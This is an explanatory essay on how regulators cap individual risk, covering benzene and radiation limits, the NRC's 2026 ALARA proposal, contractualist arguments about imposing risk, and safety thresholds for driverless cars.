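Reducing one person's risk can also increase another's. The HSE paper *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a site that replaces a large tank of a dangerous substance with drums. A leak would threaten fewer neighbors, but workers would face a new danger each time they changed a drum. HSE expects the operator to subtract the workers' added risk from the reduction in the neighbors' risk.

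### Benzene, Dutch homes and radiation

EPA adopted its best-known cap in a rule on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that a federal court had ordered the agency in 1987 to decide what risk from toxic air pollution was acceptable and then add an "ample margin of safety". The agency could consider cost only when setting the margin.

EPA (1988) proposed several ways to define acceptable risk. One ignored individual risk and accepted about one expected cancer case a year from each type of source. The final rule, EPA (1989), relied mainly on individual risk. The agency aimed to keep the risk of cancer below about one in 10,000 for someone who breathed the highest concentration near a plant for 70 years, and below one in a million for as many people as possible. It treated the one in 10,000 figure as a strong presumption rather than an absolute cap,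 and accepted about twice that risk near some plants that process the by-products of coke making. Congress endorsed this approach in 1990.

Dutch rules limit the yearly risk of death from hazardous sites to one in a million at nearby homes, schools and hospitals. Analysts calculate this risk for an imaginary person who stands unprotected at one spot all year.

Radiation rules limit the dose instead of the risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allows workers 5 rem a year and members of the public 100 millirem, or a tenth of a rem. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. In a 2026 proposal, the NRC uses an estimate that each rem adds 5 in 10,000 to a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer. With that estimate and some division, the caps can be compared:

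| Who the cap protects | Cap | Approximate risk from one year's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| US radiation workers | 5 rem a year | 1 in 400 |
| British workers | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 |
| British public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 |
| US public, radiation | 100 millirem a year | 1 in 20,000 |
| US public, benzene | about 1 in 10,000 over 70 years | 1 in 700,000 |
| Dutch residents near hazardous sites | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 |

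EPA's one in 10,000 is 70 times stricter than Britain's one in 10,000 because it covers a lifetime rather than a year. The risks also differ in kind. The Dutch cap covers sudden death in an accident, while radiation may cause a fatal cancer decades later, and the benzene figure includes people who survive their cancer.

Regulators often base a cap on risks that people already tolerate. In 1991 the NRC set the limit for workers so that their risk of death would be roughly the same as in industries without radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, was then lowering its recommended limit to an average of 2 rem a year, which carries about a one in 1,000 risk of death on the current estimate. The NRC kept its limit at 5 rem, though few American workers receive even a small fraction of that.

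### When the cap allows the higher toll

Suppose a government must choose between two sites for a plant. A remote site would expose 100 people to a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000, for an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. A city site would expose a million people to a yearly risk of one in a million, for an expected toll of one death a year. A cap of one in 10,000 on each person's yearly risk would forbid the remote site and allow the city site, even though the city site's expected toll is ten times higher.

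An operator can also comply with a cap by spreading the same harm over more people. Suppose a repair inside a reactor involves a total dose of 20 rem. Two workers would receive 10 rem each, twice the yearly limit, but 20 workers would receive 1 rem each. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths either way. The NRC reports that nuclear operators sometimes bring in extra workers to stay within the limit. The total dose may rise as a result, because each extra worker has to enter the area and learn the job.

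Some regulators add a test for disasters that does take the number of deaths into account. HSE treats the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if it exceeds one in 5,000 a year. Dutch authorities long used a guideline of one in 100,000 a year for accidents killing ten or more people, and one in ten million for those killing 100 or more. The Dutch limit falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold, so it treats one large disaster as worse than several small ones with the same total toll. The city plant would pass both tests if it killed people one at a time.

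### The case for a cap

The usual defense is that no one should be sacrificed to reduce the total number of deaths. Someone who lives near the remote plant for 50 years has about a 1 in 20 chance of dying because of it, while a city resident's chance over the same period is 1 in 20,000. The remote plant's neighbors could reasonably ask why they should bear so much of the danger when everyone benefits, and pointing to the lower total doesn't answer that question.

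A government would also seldom have only those two choices. It could build at the remote site and move the neighbors. If buying 40 homes cost £12 million and the plant ran for 30 years, the move would prevent three expected deaths, worth £6 million at £2 million each. Under a cost-benefit test, the people would stay where they are. A cap would force the company to buy the homes or make the plant safer. Buying the homes would cost £4 million per death prevented, which seems a reasonable price for not leaving 100 people in such danger, though a regulator with a fixed budget might save more lives elsewhere.

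A cap also limits the damage from bad forecasts. The company that wants to build a plant often supplies the estimates of the plant's benefits. Inflated estimates can get the plant through a cost-benefit comparison, but they can't get its site past a cap on risk. The risk estimate can be wrong too, but the regulator has only one number to check instead of two.

The fairness argument is weaker for workers because they are paid for the risk and can usually leave. This helps explain why Britain allows workers to bear ten times as much risk as the public. But a worker with few other jobs to choose from may accept almost any risk, so there is still a case for a cap.

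### Adler's objection

The law professor Matthew Adler argues in *Against 'Individual Risk'* (2005) that regulators should stop basing decisions on the risk to one person and instead use population risk (the number of deaths a hazard causes) or another measure that reflects how many people are exposed. American agencies, including the EPA, the NRC and the FDA, commonly use individual-risk tests. A regulator who applies only such a test treats a hazard that threatens ten people the same as one that poses the same risk to each of ten million.

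The problem grows when there are many sources. If 200 factories each add a yearly risk of one in a million for the same town, each factory meets a cap of one in 10,000, but residents face a combined risk of one in 5,000. A regulator can fix this by applying the cap to each person's combined risk, though it must then decide which factories must cut back. In practice, regulators often look at one type of source at a time. A later EPA proposal, for example, assessed the risk remaining from makers of synthetic organic chemicals after they had installed the required controls, but people who live near those plants may also live near a refinery.

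A combined cap doesn't help if the factories are in 200 different towns. With a million people in each town, the expected toll is 200 deaths a year, and nobody's risk is above one in a million. To prevent these deaths, a regulator has to look at the total.

Adler also questions what a person's "risk" is. If it is the share of similar people who die, it depends on whether the analyst counts as similar all neighbors, only elderly ones, or only elderly ones with asthma. Adler prefers the Bayesian view, which defines risk as how strongly the evidence supports expecting a death. On that view, whether a rule meets a cap on risk can depend on how much officials know. The rule that adds a one-in-a-million risk for ten million people meets a cap of one in 10,000, but it exceeds the cap once a blood test shows that 1,000 of them bear all the risk.

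A defender of caps can accept that result. Once officials know who is in danger, they can warn or move those people, so they have a stronger duty to them. The objection about numbers is harder to answer, but it mainly counts against using a cap as the only test. A regulator can forbid very high individual risks and still pay to reduce low ones that affect many people. A lower threshold, such as HSE's one in a million, is a greater danger if officials stop looking for cheap ways to reduce the risks below it.

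### Radiation "as low as reasonably achievable"

For about 50 years, American nuclear sites and hospitals have had to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when doses are already below the limits. This duty resembles the British duty to reduce risk. ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

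In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and the duty, as part of a plan to quadruple nuclear power by 2050. The Energy Department, which has its own rules for its laboratories and contractors, acted first. *DOE eliminates Eisenhower-era radiation standard to boost nuclear projects* (Camacho, 2026) reports that its secretary, Chris Wright, initialed a memo against ALARA on January 9, 2026. A week later a spokesperson said the standards had not been removed or modified "as of now", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA* (2026). By July, the Associated Press was reporting that the department had stopped using ALARA. As quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Department of Energy Seeks to Eliminate Radiation Protections Requiring Controls*, the memo would remove ALARA from the regulation protecting workers only after a formal rulemaking, which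 may explain some of the confusion.

The NRC proposed its own change on July 1, 2026, and took comments until August 31. It planned to issue the final rule in November, according to AIP, a physics organization. The proposal keeps the linear model, because the NRC found no better one that scientists agree on. The NRC adds that if there is a threshold below which radiation doesn't cause cancer, it is probably no higher than 1 rem. But the proposal drops ALARA, because the NRC says the duty is vague and that inspectors and operators have often pushed for lower doses with no reasonable stopping point.

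Under the proposal, specific precautions would begin at fixed doses, such as safety training for workers expected to receive more than 100 millirem a year and dose monitoring for those expected to receive more than 500. Planned guidance would let an operator skip an extra precaution that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. (A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people.) At 5 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, that is $10.4 million per death prevented. An operator could skip a $100,000 shield that avoided 10 person-rem, but not a $40,000 one. Britain would require more, since an operator there can skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

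A fixed price is a sensible answer to the NRC's complaint. Operators set their own prices, which vary widely and are generally well above $5,200, so they may be spending money to prevent tiny doses when it would save more lives elsewhere. But the NRC could state a price without abolishing ALARA. Fortune (2026) reports that Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, wants the agency to improve the principle rather than abolish it, because it already allows tradeoffs. Katy Huff, a former head of nuclear energy at the Energy Department, also favors making it clearer. The NRC replies that clarification alone wouldn't produce a lasting change in how people apply it.

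The guidance would also let operators skip the cost test when they expect a member of the public to receive less than 25 millirem a year. Adler's objection applies to this exemption. If 10,000 people each received 24 millirem a year, the total would be 240 person-rem, and avoiding it would be worth about $1.2 million a year at the NRC's price. Such a case is unlikely, because operators calculate the dose for an imaginary neighbor with the greatest possible exposure. In the emissions studies EPA used for its current rule, most of the 412 facilities gave even their most exposed neighbors no more than 1 millirem. Requiring a rough estimate of the total would still add little work.

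The proposal would also raise the dose at which emissions from a site trigger extra requirements, from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Exposure to 25 millirem a year for 70 years adds nearly 9 in 10,000 to a person's chance of dying of cancer, about nine times the level in the benzene rule. The NRC calls this small beside the 20 percent of Americans who die of cancer anyway, but almost any imposed risk would look small by that comparison.

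McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as telling reporters that the exposure standards for workers and the public "are not changing". The basic limits would stay the same, but the NRC's proposal would make them easier to exceed. A worker could receive up to 10 rem in one year if their five-year total stayed within 25 rem, which still limits their long-term risk. This would require less paperwork than an existing exception that nobody has used. Any site could also apply for a higher public limit, and the proposal would remove the present ceiling of 500 millirem on such requests. The NRC would review each request and expects to approve few that affect large populations, but without a fixed ceiling, the public limit would no longer be a true cap.

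The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save industry and regulators about $10.5 million a year. If each person-rem of radiation exposure is valued at $5,200, about 2,000 more person-rem a year, or one expected death, would cancel out those savings. The estimate leaves out any benefit from building new reactors sooner, which is the main reason the administration wants the change.

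## Can such a rule be justified to the people it kills?

Defenders usually argue that the rule improved everyone's prospects before anybody knew who would die, so everyone had reason to accept it, including the people it later killed. Critics reply that when a rule covers millions of people, officials know that somebody will die, and that having had good odds doesn't help that person. Some rules also worsen certain people's prospects from the start, and those rules need a different defense.

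### Choosing without knowing who you are

In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proposed judging social arrangements by imagining a chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone affected. If she cares only about how her own life goes, she will pick the arrangement with the highest average well-being.

Harsanyi's chooser, who is equally likely to be anyone in either place, would pick a plant at a remote site with 100 neighbors over one in a city of a million people. The remote plant gives her a yearly risk of death of about one in 10 million, and the city plant about one in a million. But a woman who already lives next to the remote site would face a yearly risk of one in 1,000, and she can fairly object that she was never equally likely to be one of the city's residents.

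The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing who they were. He thought they would refuse to gamble with so much at stake, and would choose principles that made the worst position as good as possible.

Philosophers call this kind of imagined agreement hypothetical consent. Governments rely on it because they can't get real consent from everyone who breathes the air or crosses a road. In a 1973 essay about Rawls, Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all and so binds no one. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know it was valuable. If he learns its value on Tuesday, nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A dying patient could likewise object that a rule doesn't bind her just because she would have accepted it while she was well.

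Dworkin thought an imagined agreement could still point to a good argument. If poker players find in the middle of a hand that a card is missing, the player with the best cards may not want a new deal. The others can say he would have agreed to one if they had discussed it beforehand, but they are really arguing that a new deal is fair. Similarly, if a driver would have accepted a speed limit, her reasons for accepting it are what matter.

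### Complaints, one person at a time

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. Under this theory, called contractualism, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and they can't reasonably reject it if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

Scanlon did not let small complaints add up. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) recounts his example of a worker in a television station who is getting extremely painful electric shocks and can be freed only by interrupting a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon would free him however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint anywhere near as strong as the worker's.

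Contractualism seems to forbid most of the rules in use. A higher speed limit kills people to save drivers a few minutes, which are no more important than a few minutes of football. Whether it does forbid them depends on when people make their complaints. In ex post contractualism, a person's complaint depends on what finally happens to them, so someone who dies has a complaint about death. In ex ante contractualism, it depends on their prospects and is reduced in proportion to the risk.

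The philosopher Aaron James defended the ex ante version in 2012. He wrote that on the ex post version, "complaints of death will always carry the day" (quoted in Endörfer 2025, *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*). James added that the risks someone must consider depend on what that person can know. A driver going to the store may ignore the tiny chance of killing someone, but an authority that regulates thousands of such trips can see the pattern and may have to act on it.

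### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, gave the best-known defense of the ex ante view. He imagined a virus that will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine, and it can produce only one:

| Vaccine | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but with one leg permanently paralyzed |
| 2 | Each child has a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, independently of the others |
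| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, but the vaccine can't help 1,000 children whose names are known, and they die |

Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about 1,000 deaths. Frick nevertheless ranked vaccine 2 first, vaccine 1 next and vaccine 3 last.

His argument begins with a single child, and Rüger (2018) puts numbers on it in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg 8 and death 0, vaccine 1 gives the child an expected 8 and vaccine 2 gives her 9.99. Anyone who cared only about her would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so a government that chooses vaccine 2 can tell each of them, whatever happens, that it did what was best for them on the evidence it had. It can't say this about vaccine 3 to the 1,000 named children, who would each have survived if given vaccine 1.

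This reasoning relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, the principle that we should choose an option if it gives every person better prospects than any alternative. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article.

### A lottery for medical experiments

Scanlon had rejected the ex ante view in 1998 because it seemed to permit some terrible rules. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, gives the example of a rule that forces a few randomly chosen people into painful and dangerous medical experiments. If the experiments led to enough cures, the rule would improve everyone's prospects.

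Frick answered with the decomposition test, which requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable to every person when it is carried out. Drawing the names may pass, since everyone has the same small chance of selection. But when the guards come for the man whose name was drawn, he can object because his prospects are now dreadful. The fairness of the earlier lottery doesn't weaken his complaint. Vaccine 2 passes because the injection is itself the gamble, and nobody has to act against a known victim.

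Most speed limits pass for the same reason. A limit on what a health service will pay for a year of healthy life is harder to justify. Officials set it before anyone knows which patients will need an expensive drug, but someone must later refuse the drug to a particular woman. By then she may face near-certain death, while each of the other patients who need the money may lose only a small chance of better health. Applied strictly, Frick's test would require the health service to pay for her drug, then for the next patient's, until the limit had no effect. The test explains what is wrong with the medical lottery, but a health service with a fixed budget could hardly follow it.

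### Someone will certainly die

Ex post contractualists reply that the ex ante view discounts a complaint that somebody is sure to have. Sophia Reibetanz Moreau made this argument in 1998 with a case that Suikkanen retells. One hundred laborers are about to work in a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. You can find and remove the mine, but the bad weather will give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as harmful as the explosion. Each laborer has a 1 percent chance of suffering a harm ten times as bad as yours. On the ex ante view, each laborer's complaint is therefore only a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine in place.

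Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is plainly wrong. One laborer will suffer the whole injury, and she sees no reason to discount his complaint just because we don't know who he is. The same goes for the children who will die if the government chooses vaccine 2, so on the ex post view it must choose vaccine 1, which leaves a million children with a paralyzed leg.

Frick answers that if only one girl needed a vaccine, it would be right to give her vaccine 2, and she would have no complaint if she were unlucky. It would be odd if she gained a strong complaint merely because 999,999 other children took the same gamble. This is a good reply for the vaccines, but it doesn't work for the mine, where staying in bed benefits only you.

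Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue against the ex ante Pareto principle. They begin with the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 decision about mammograms, which they present as a real choice between slightly better prospects for everyone and a better outcome for those who end up worst off. Their argument can be illustrated with two people and a coin toss. One policy gives each person a well-being of 6. The second gives one person 10 and the other 3, depending on the toss, so each expects 6.5. If you care especially about whoever does worst, you would choose the equal policy if you knew how the coin would land, whether heads or tails. Since you already know what you would choose with full information, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say, you should choose it now.

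In Frick's case, the argument favors vaccine 1. A government with a list of the children whom vaccine 2 would fail to save couldn't justify sacrificing them to spare the others a paralyzed leg, no matter which children were on the list.

This is the strongest argument on the ex post side, but real governments rarely have so few options. A health service with such a list would give vaccine 1 to the 1,000 children on it and vaccine 2 to everyone else. Full information is valuable mainly because it makes better options possible, so what officials would do with it is a poor guide to what they should do without it. Its value does give them a reason to look for the list, for example by funding research into who is likely to react badly to a vaccine.

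### One known miner against a hundred

The ex ante view gives great weight to a person who will die without help. In another of Frick's cases, a miner named Jones is trapped and will die unless his employer pays for a costly rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other workers, cutting each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3 percent to 1 percent and saving two lives on average. Under Frick's ex ante view, the employer should rescue Jones, because he faces certain death and nobody else's risk would change by more than two percentage points.

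Jones has priority here because his risk is larger. Knowing who he is would make no difference if he faced the same danger as everyone else. This is a better argument for rescuing identified people than the sympathy they attract, but it applies only when the danger is concentrated on them.

The ex ante view can also require letting many people die to save one. With 1,000 other workers, rescuing Jones would lead to 20 deaths on average, and Frick concedes that at some point the employer should let Jones die. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) gives a starker example. A lottery will kill 800 of New York's eight million residents, and you can either stop it or save one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker's risk is one in 10,000, so on the ex ante view you should save Ted.

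Frick responds that contractualism covers only part of morality, and that a much greater loss of life can override it. Rüger objects that this seems to be appealing to utilitarianism whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer, and that ex post contractualists could do the same to avoid choosing vaccine 1. He also imagines a computer fault that erases the names of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 can't help. Every child then has the same prospects as with vaccine 2, so the ex ante view permits vaccine 3. If a technician recovers the file, the ex ante view forbids it again, although the same children would die either way.

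A defender can reply that it is often worse to go ahead once you know whom you are about to kill. But if losing a file can make this much moral difference, officials have a reason not to find out who is in danger.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a similar conflict in preventive medicine. A large number of people at small risk can have more cases of illness than a small number at high risk, so helping those in most danger may not save the most lives. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism matches common intuitions in many of these cases but may be impossible to reconcile with all of them.

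### Does the ex ante view add people up?

Contractualists want to stop many small benefits from outweighing one person's life. Rüger argues that the ex ante view in effect lets this happen. In one example, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of extra-heavy glass and one of ordinary glass. You must choose whether he fires at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, where flying glass will permanently disfigure the hostages and lower each hostage's well-being from 10 to 9.5.

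If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to save her. When nobody can tell who is in which box, each hostage expects 9.62 if the villain kills the person in the ordinary box and 9.52 if he fires at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let the person in the ordinary box die.

Under the ex ante view, whether to save the person in the ordinary box depends on the number of hostages. The view favors saving that person if there are 20 hostages, favors neither choice if there are 21, and favors letting that person die if there are 22 or more. Yet the worst thing that can happen to any hostage is the same in every case. To Rüger, this looks just like the adding up that contractualism was supposed to avoid.

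Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". With more hostages, each has a smaller chance of being in the ordinary box, so the number affects what each person would want for herself, and nobody has to add one hostage's injuries to another's. He is right that the method involves no adding, but when everyone has the same prospects, it gives the result a utilitarian would reach by adding. Harsanyi proved a more general version of this in 1955. If individuals and society both judge risky choices by expected utility, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers (the ex ante Pareto principle), then society must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Someone who accepts the Pareto principle but wants to avoid this sum has to reject one of the other assumptions.

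### Positions in between

Steuwer defends an ex ante view based on objective probabilities, meaning chances that exist in the world regardless of what officials know. In a case he takes from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, a government can avert a disaster in one of two ways. The first will cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose his leg. The second will release dust over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one, who has a rare genetic predisposition. That person is certain to die if the dust is released, even though officials, who don't know who it is, would put each Californian's risk at one in 40 million. Steuwer therefore gives that person's complaint full weight, and he concludes that the government must let Bob lose his leg. If a truly random roulette wheel picked the victim instead, nobody would be doomed in advance, and Steuwer would allow the government to spare Bob.

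*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* describes a similar gap in the principle. A policy can look good for a Californian when she is identified by name and terrible for her when she is identified as "the person with the predisposition". The claim that a policy improves everyone's prospects is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how to identify people.

Steuwer's view would be hard for a regulator to use. On this view, if a hidden trait determines who gets a fatal blood clot from a vaccine, each person with that trait has a full complaint, but if the clots are truly random, nobody has one. Doctors seldom know which is true, and it seems strange for the answer to decide whether a vaccination program is wrong. Frick thinks the distinction makes no moral difference.

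Suikkanen keeps the ex post perspective but lets people object to the risks they lived under as well as the harms they suffered. A child who dies after vaccine 2 can complain of her death, but everyone given vaccine 1 can complain of a paralyzed leg and of having had no chance to avoid it. Suikkanen argues that this makes vaccine 2 permissible. To set a speed limit this way, someone would have to decide how much a low prior risk reduces the weight of a death.

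Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, proposes choosing the option against which the expected strongest complaint is weakest. In the mine with 100 other workers, there is about an 87 percent chance that better safety would save at least one of them, so Jones, who is certain to die without rescue, has the stronger complaint and is rescued. With 1,000 workers that chance is almost 100 percent, so the complaints are practically equal and the number of deaths would have to break the tie.

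Francis starts from partial aggregation, the view that enough serious harms, such as lost limbs, can outweigh a somewhat worse one, such as a death, but no number of trivial harms, such as headaches, can. Suppose you must choose between helping 100 Texans who face certain death and eight million New Yorkers who face a one in 10,000 chance that all of them will die. Helping the New Yorkers would save 800 lives on average. The standard ex ante view ignores their claims because each person's risk is so small. Francis argues that these claims must count because each person could die, though each claim should be discounted by its improbability when the claims are added together. On this view, you should help the New Yorkers.

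On the same view, small benefits can outweigh deaths when the risk is spread thinly over many people. Francis's example is the screens on airplane seats. If air pollution is proportional to spending, the pollution from making them causes roughly 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that airlines should do without them. If making them poisoned a few known people with a rare allergy every year, the case for stopping would seem much stronger. Joe Horton, a critic of such views, finds it bizarre that trivial harms could never outweigh known lives but could outweigh unknown ones. Francis replies that a person facing certain death has a powerful complaint that nobody has when everyone's risk is tiny.

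This comes closest to how governments treat roads and air, where they weigh small gains against statistical deaths but wouldn't kill a known person for such gains. It also avoids Frick's extreme preference for people like Jones and Ted.

Contractualists also disagree about whether two options with the same expected deaths are morally equal. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that for ex post contractualists they sometimes aren't. Suppose you must either shoot at a person with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Zameska says to destroy the box, because the person in front of the gun certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may be empty. The same reasoning seems to apply even if the box might contain 100 people, which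 Zameska accepts may count against contractualism. The distinction matters little for speed limits, which endanger people who already exist, but it could matter for radiation that may harm people who might never be born.

### Who loses even in prospect?

The ex ante defense works only if a rule really does improve people's prospects, and existing practices vary a good deal:

- **Speed limits.** The higher American limits of 1987 probably worsened the average person's prospects, if van Benthem's estimates are right. Children who walk to school lose more from faster traffic because they save no time.
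- **Screening ages.** Everyone who lives long enough passes through every age, so a late starting age treats people fairly evenly over their lives. Black American women still lose more than others by waiting until 50, because they are more likely to die of breast cancer.
- **Drug budgets.** People who don't know what illnesses they will get can expect to gain from a limit on what the health service pays. A child born with a rare disease that is expensive to treat never had that prospect.
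- **Vaccines.** Most recipients gain, but a healthy British 25-year-old offered the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 probably didn't, at least if another vaccine would soon be available.
- **Hazardous sites.** People who live next to a plant bear most of the risk, and unless they get jobs, cheaper homes or payments in return, they simply lose.

Ex ante contractualism can permit a rule that makes some people worse off, as long as forbidding it would burden someone else more. In Endörfer's hypothetical air travel example, ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of a severe injury from falling debris. Each has a much smaller complaint than a traveler who would have to give up flying, so flights may continue.

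In the two-plant case, the same comparison rules out the remote site, because each of its neighbors has a much stronger complaint than any city resident. Ex ante contractualism therefore supports a risk cap and, like the cap, has the weakness of ignoring how many people are exposed.

A government could also defend its rules as a package, since someone who loses from a speed limit may gain from a vaccine program. But the gains and losses may not balance. A poor family might live beside both a chemical plant and a busy road, and have little use for cheaper flights.

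In *Risk and justice*, Cai (2023) treats many common risks as imposed by society through its choice of institutions. Cai argues that imposing these risks sets back people's interest in autonomy, so society must share risk fairly. Under a principle of Cai's that Endörfer discusses, society may impose a risk only if it guarantees the victims enough compensation to reduce their harm to a reasonable extent.

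Endörfer argues that the ex ante view can't explain why anyone should fully compensate victims for their injuries. One of the people under the flight paths, an Amish farmer named Jeb, loses an arm to falling debris. If fair compensation for an arm were $2 million, under the ex ante view it would be enough to pay each of the ten million people $2 in advance and give Jeb nothing more, which Endörfer calls callous.

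A defender could say that Jeb might have spent his $2 on insurance that paid out $2 million. But many people wouldn't buy it, and a government that expects ten such injuries can arrange the insurance itself at the same cost. The ex post view supports such insurance more directly, because it starts from what Jeb has lost. It also becomes less restrictive when compensation is possible, since a well-compensated victim has a weaker complaint.

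Money can't compensate someone who has died. If people face a deadly risk that brings them little or no benefit, the government has to do more for them beforehand, by making the hazard safer, moving it or giving them a share of the income it produces. If the government has done all it reasonably can and the risk to them still outweighs their expected benefit, the only justification is that the alternative would kill or seriously harm many more people.

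## How much safer than human drivers must driverless cars be?

Governments haven't agreed on an answer. British law aims for driverless cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A German ethics commission asked only that they do less harm than human drivers, and American federal rules set no level. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have in the same places. Its cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they kill fewer people.

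### RAND's case for starting early

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organization, compared rules that would let driverless cars go on sale once they were 10, 75 or 90 percent safer than the average human driver. They ran a model of American road deaths through 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast the cars improved, how quickly people switched to them and how much people drove. They concluded in *The Enemy of Good* that waiting for safer cars never led to fewer deaths in the long term, and sometimes led to more than half a million extra deaths. The 10 percent rule also saved more lives in the short term in nearly all the futures, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

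RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, driverless cars go on sale in 2020 at 10 percent safer than human drivers, become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and account for 80 percent of miles driven by 2060. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, the cars are nearly perfect when they go on sale in 2040, take 30 years to reach 80 percent of miles and save 580,000 lives by 2070.

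Little of the difference comes from lives saved in the early years. In a rough version of the comparison, with 40,000 road deaths a year and steady growth in both safety and use, the early start saves 840,000 lives and the late one saves 430,000. Only about 57,000 of the 840,000 are saved before 2035. The early start saves more lives mainly because many people are already using the cars by the time they become very safe. Once the cars cover 80 percent of miles and are 90 percent safer than human drivers, they save almost 29,000 lives a year.

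The result therefore depends on how the cars improve and how fast people adopt them. Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars learn mostly from driving on public roads, so keeping them off the roads also slows their improvement. Suppose instead that developers could make them 90 percent safer by 2035 using only simulators and small test fleets. In the rough version, waiting until then would save as many lives as starting in 2020 only if the cars were driving 80 percent of miles within about 12 years. Private buyers would probably take longer because they keep their cars for many years.

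A bad crash could also turn the public against the cars. If governments responded by banning them until 2040, and adoption then took 40 years, the early start would save about 320,000 lives by 2070, fewer than waiting. Kalra herself thought the best threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, partly for this reason. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, and said the company had no influence on the work.)

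One company did suffer such a backlash. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. But Waymo went on expanding, so the damage to the industry was limited.

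Kalra had suggested a still looser rule in RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016). She wrote that there is an argument for allowing cars that are less safe than the average driver if early use makes them improve faster. Suppose cars that are 10 percent worse cover 1 percent of miles for two years, causing 80 extra deaths. If this brought forward an eventual saving of 29,000 lives a year by one month, it would save 2,400 people. But for those two years the cars would put everyone near them at greater risk, for a later gain that nobody could guarantee.

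### Proving a low death rate

Koopman and Wagner point out in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) that the RAND model assumed perfect knowledge of how safe the cars were when they went on sale. A regulator has to estimate this, and deaths are too rare for test drives to reveal much.

Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a driverless fleet covers *n* miles without a death. If its true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* is about 3. This gives a simple rule for the highest death rate that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence:

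upper limit on death rate = 3 ÷ miles driven without a death

By the same rule, a drug that kills none of 3,000 patients could still kill one in 1,000. To get the limit down to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If one person dies along the way, the fleet must drive about 435 million miles in total.

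Estimating the death rate itself takes far longer. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths, so an estimate within 20 percent of the true rate requires about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

A car that is only slightly safer than human drivers is especially hard to identify. By a similar calculation, a car that is 10 percent safer would have to drive about 22 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of proving that it is safer at all. So nobody could use test drives to enforce the 10 percent rule that did best in RAND's model. By contrast, a car that is 90 percent safer has about a 74 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death.

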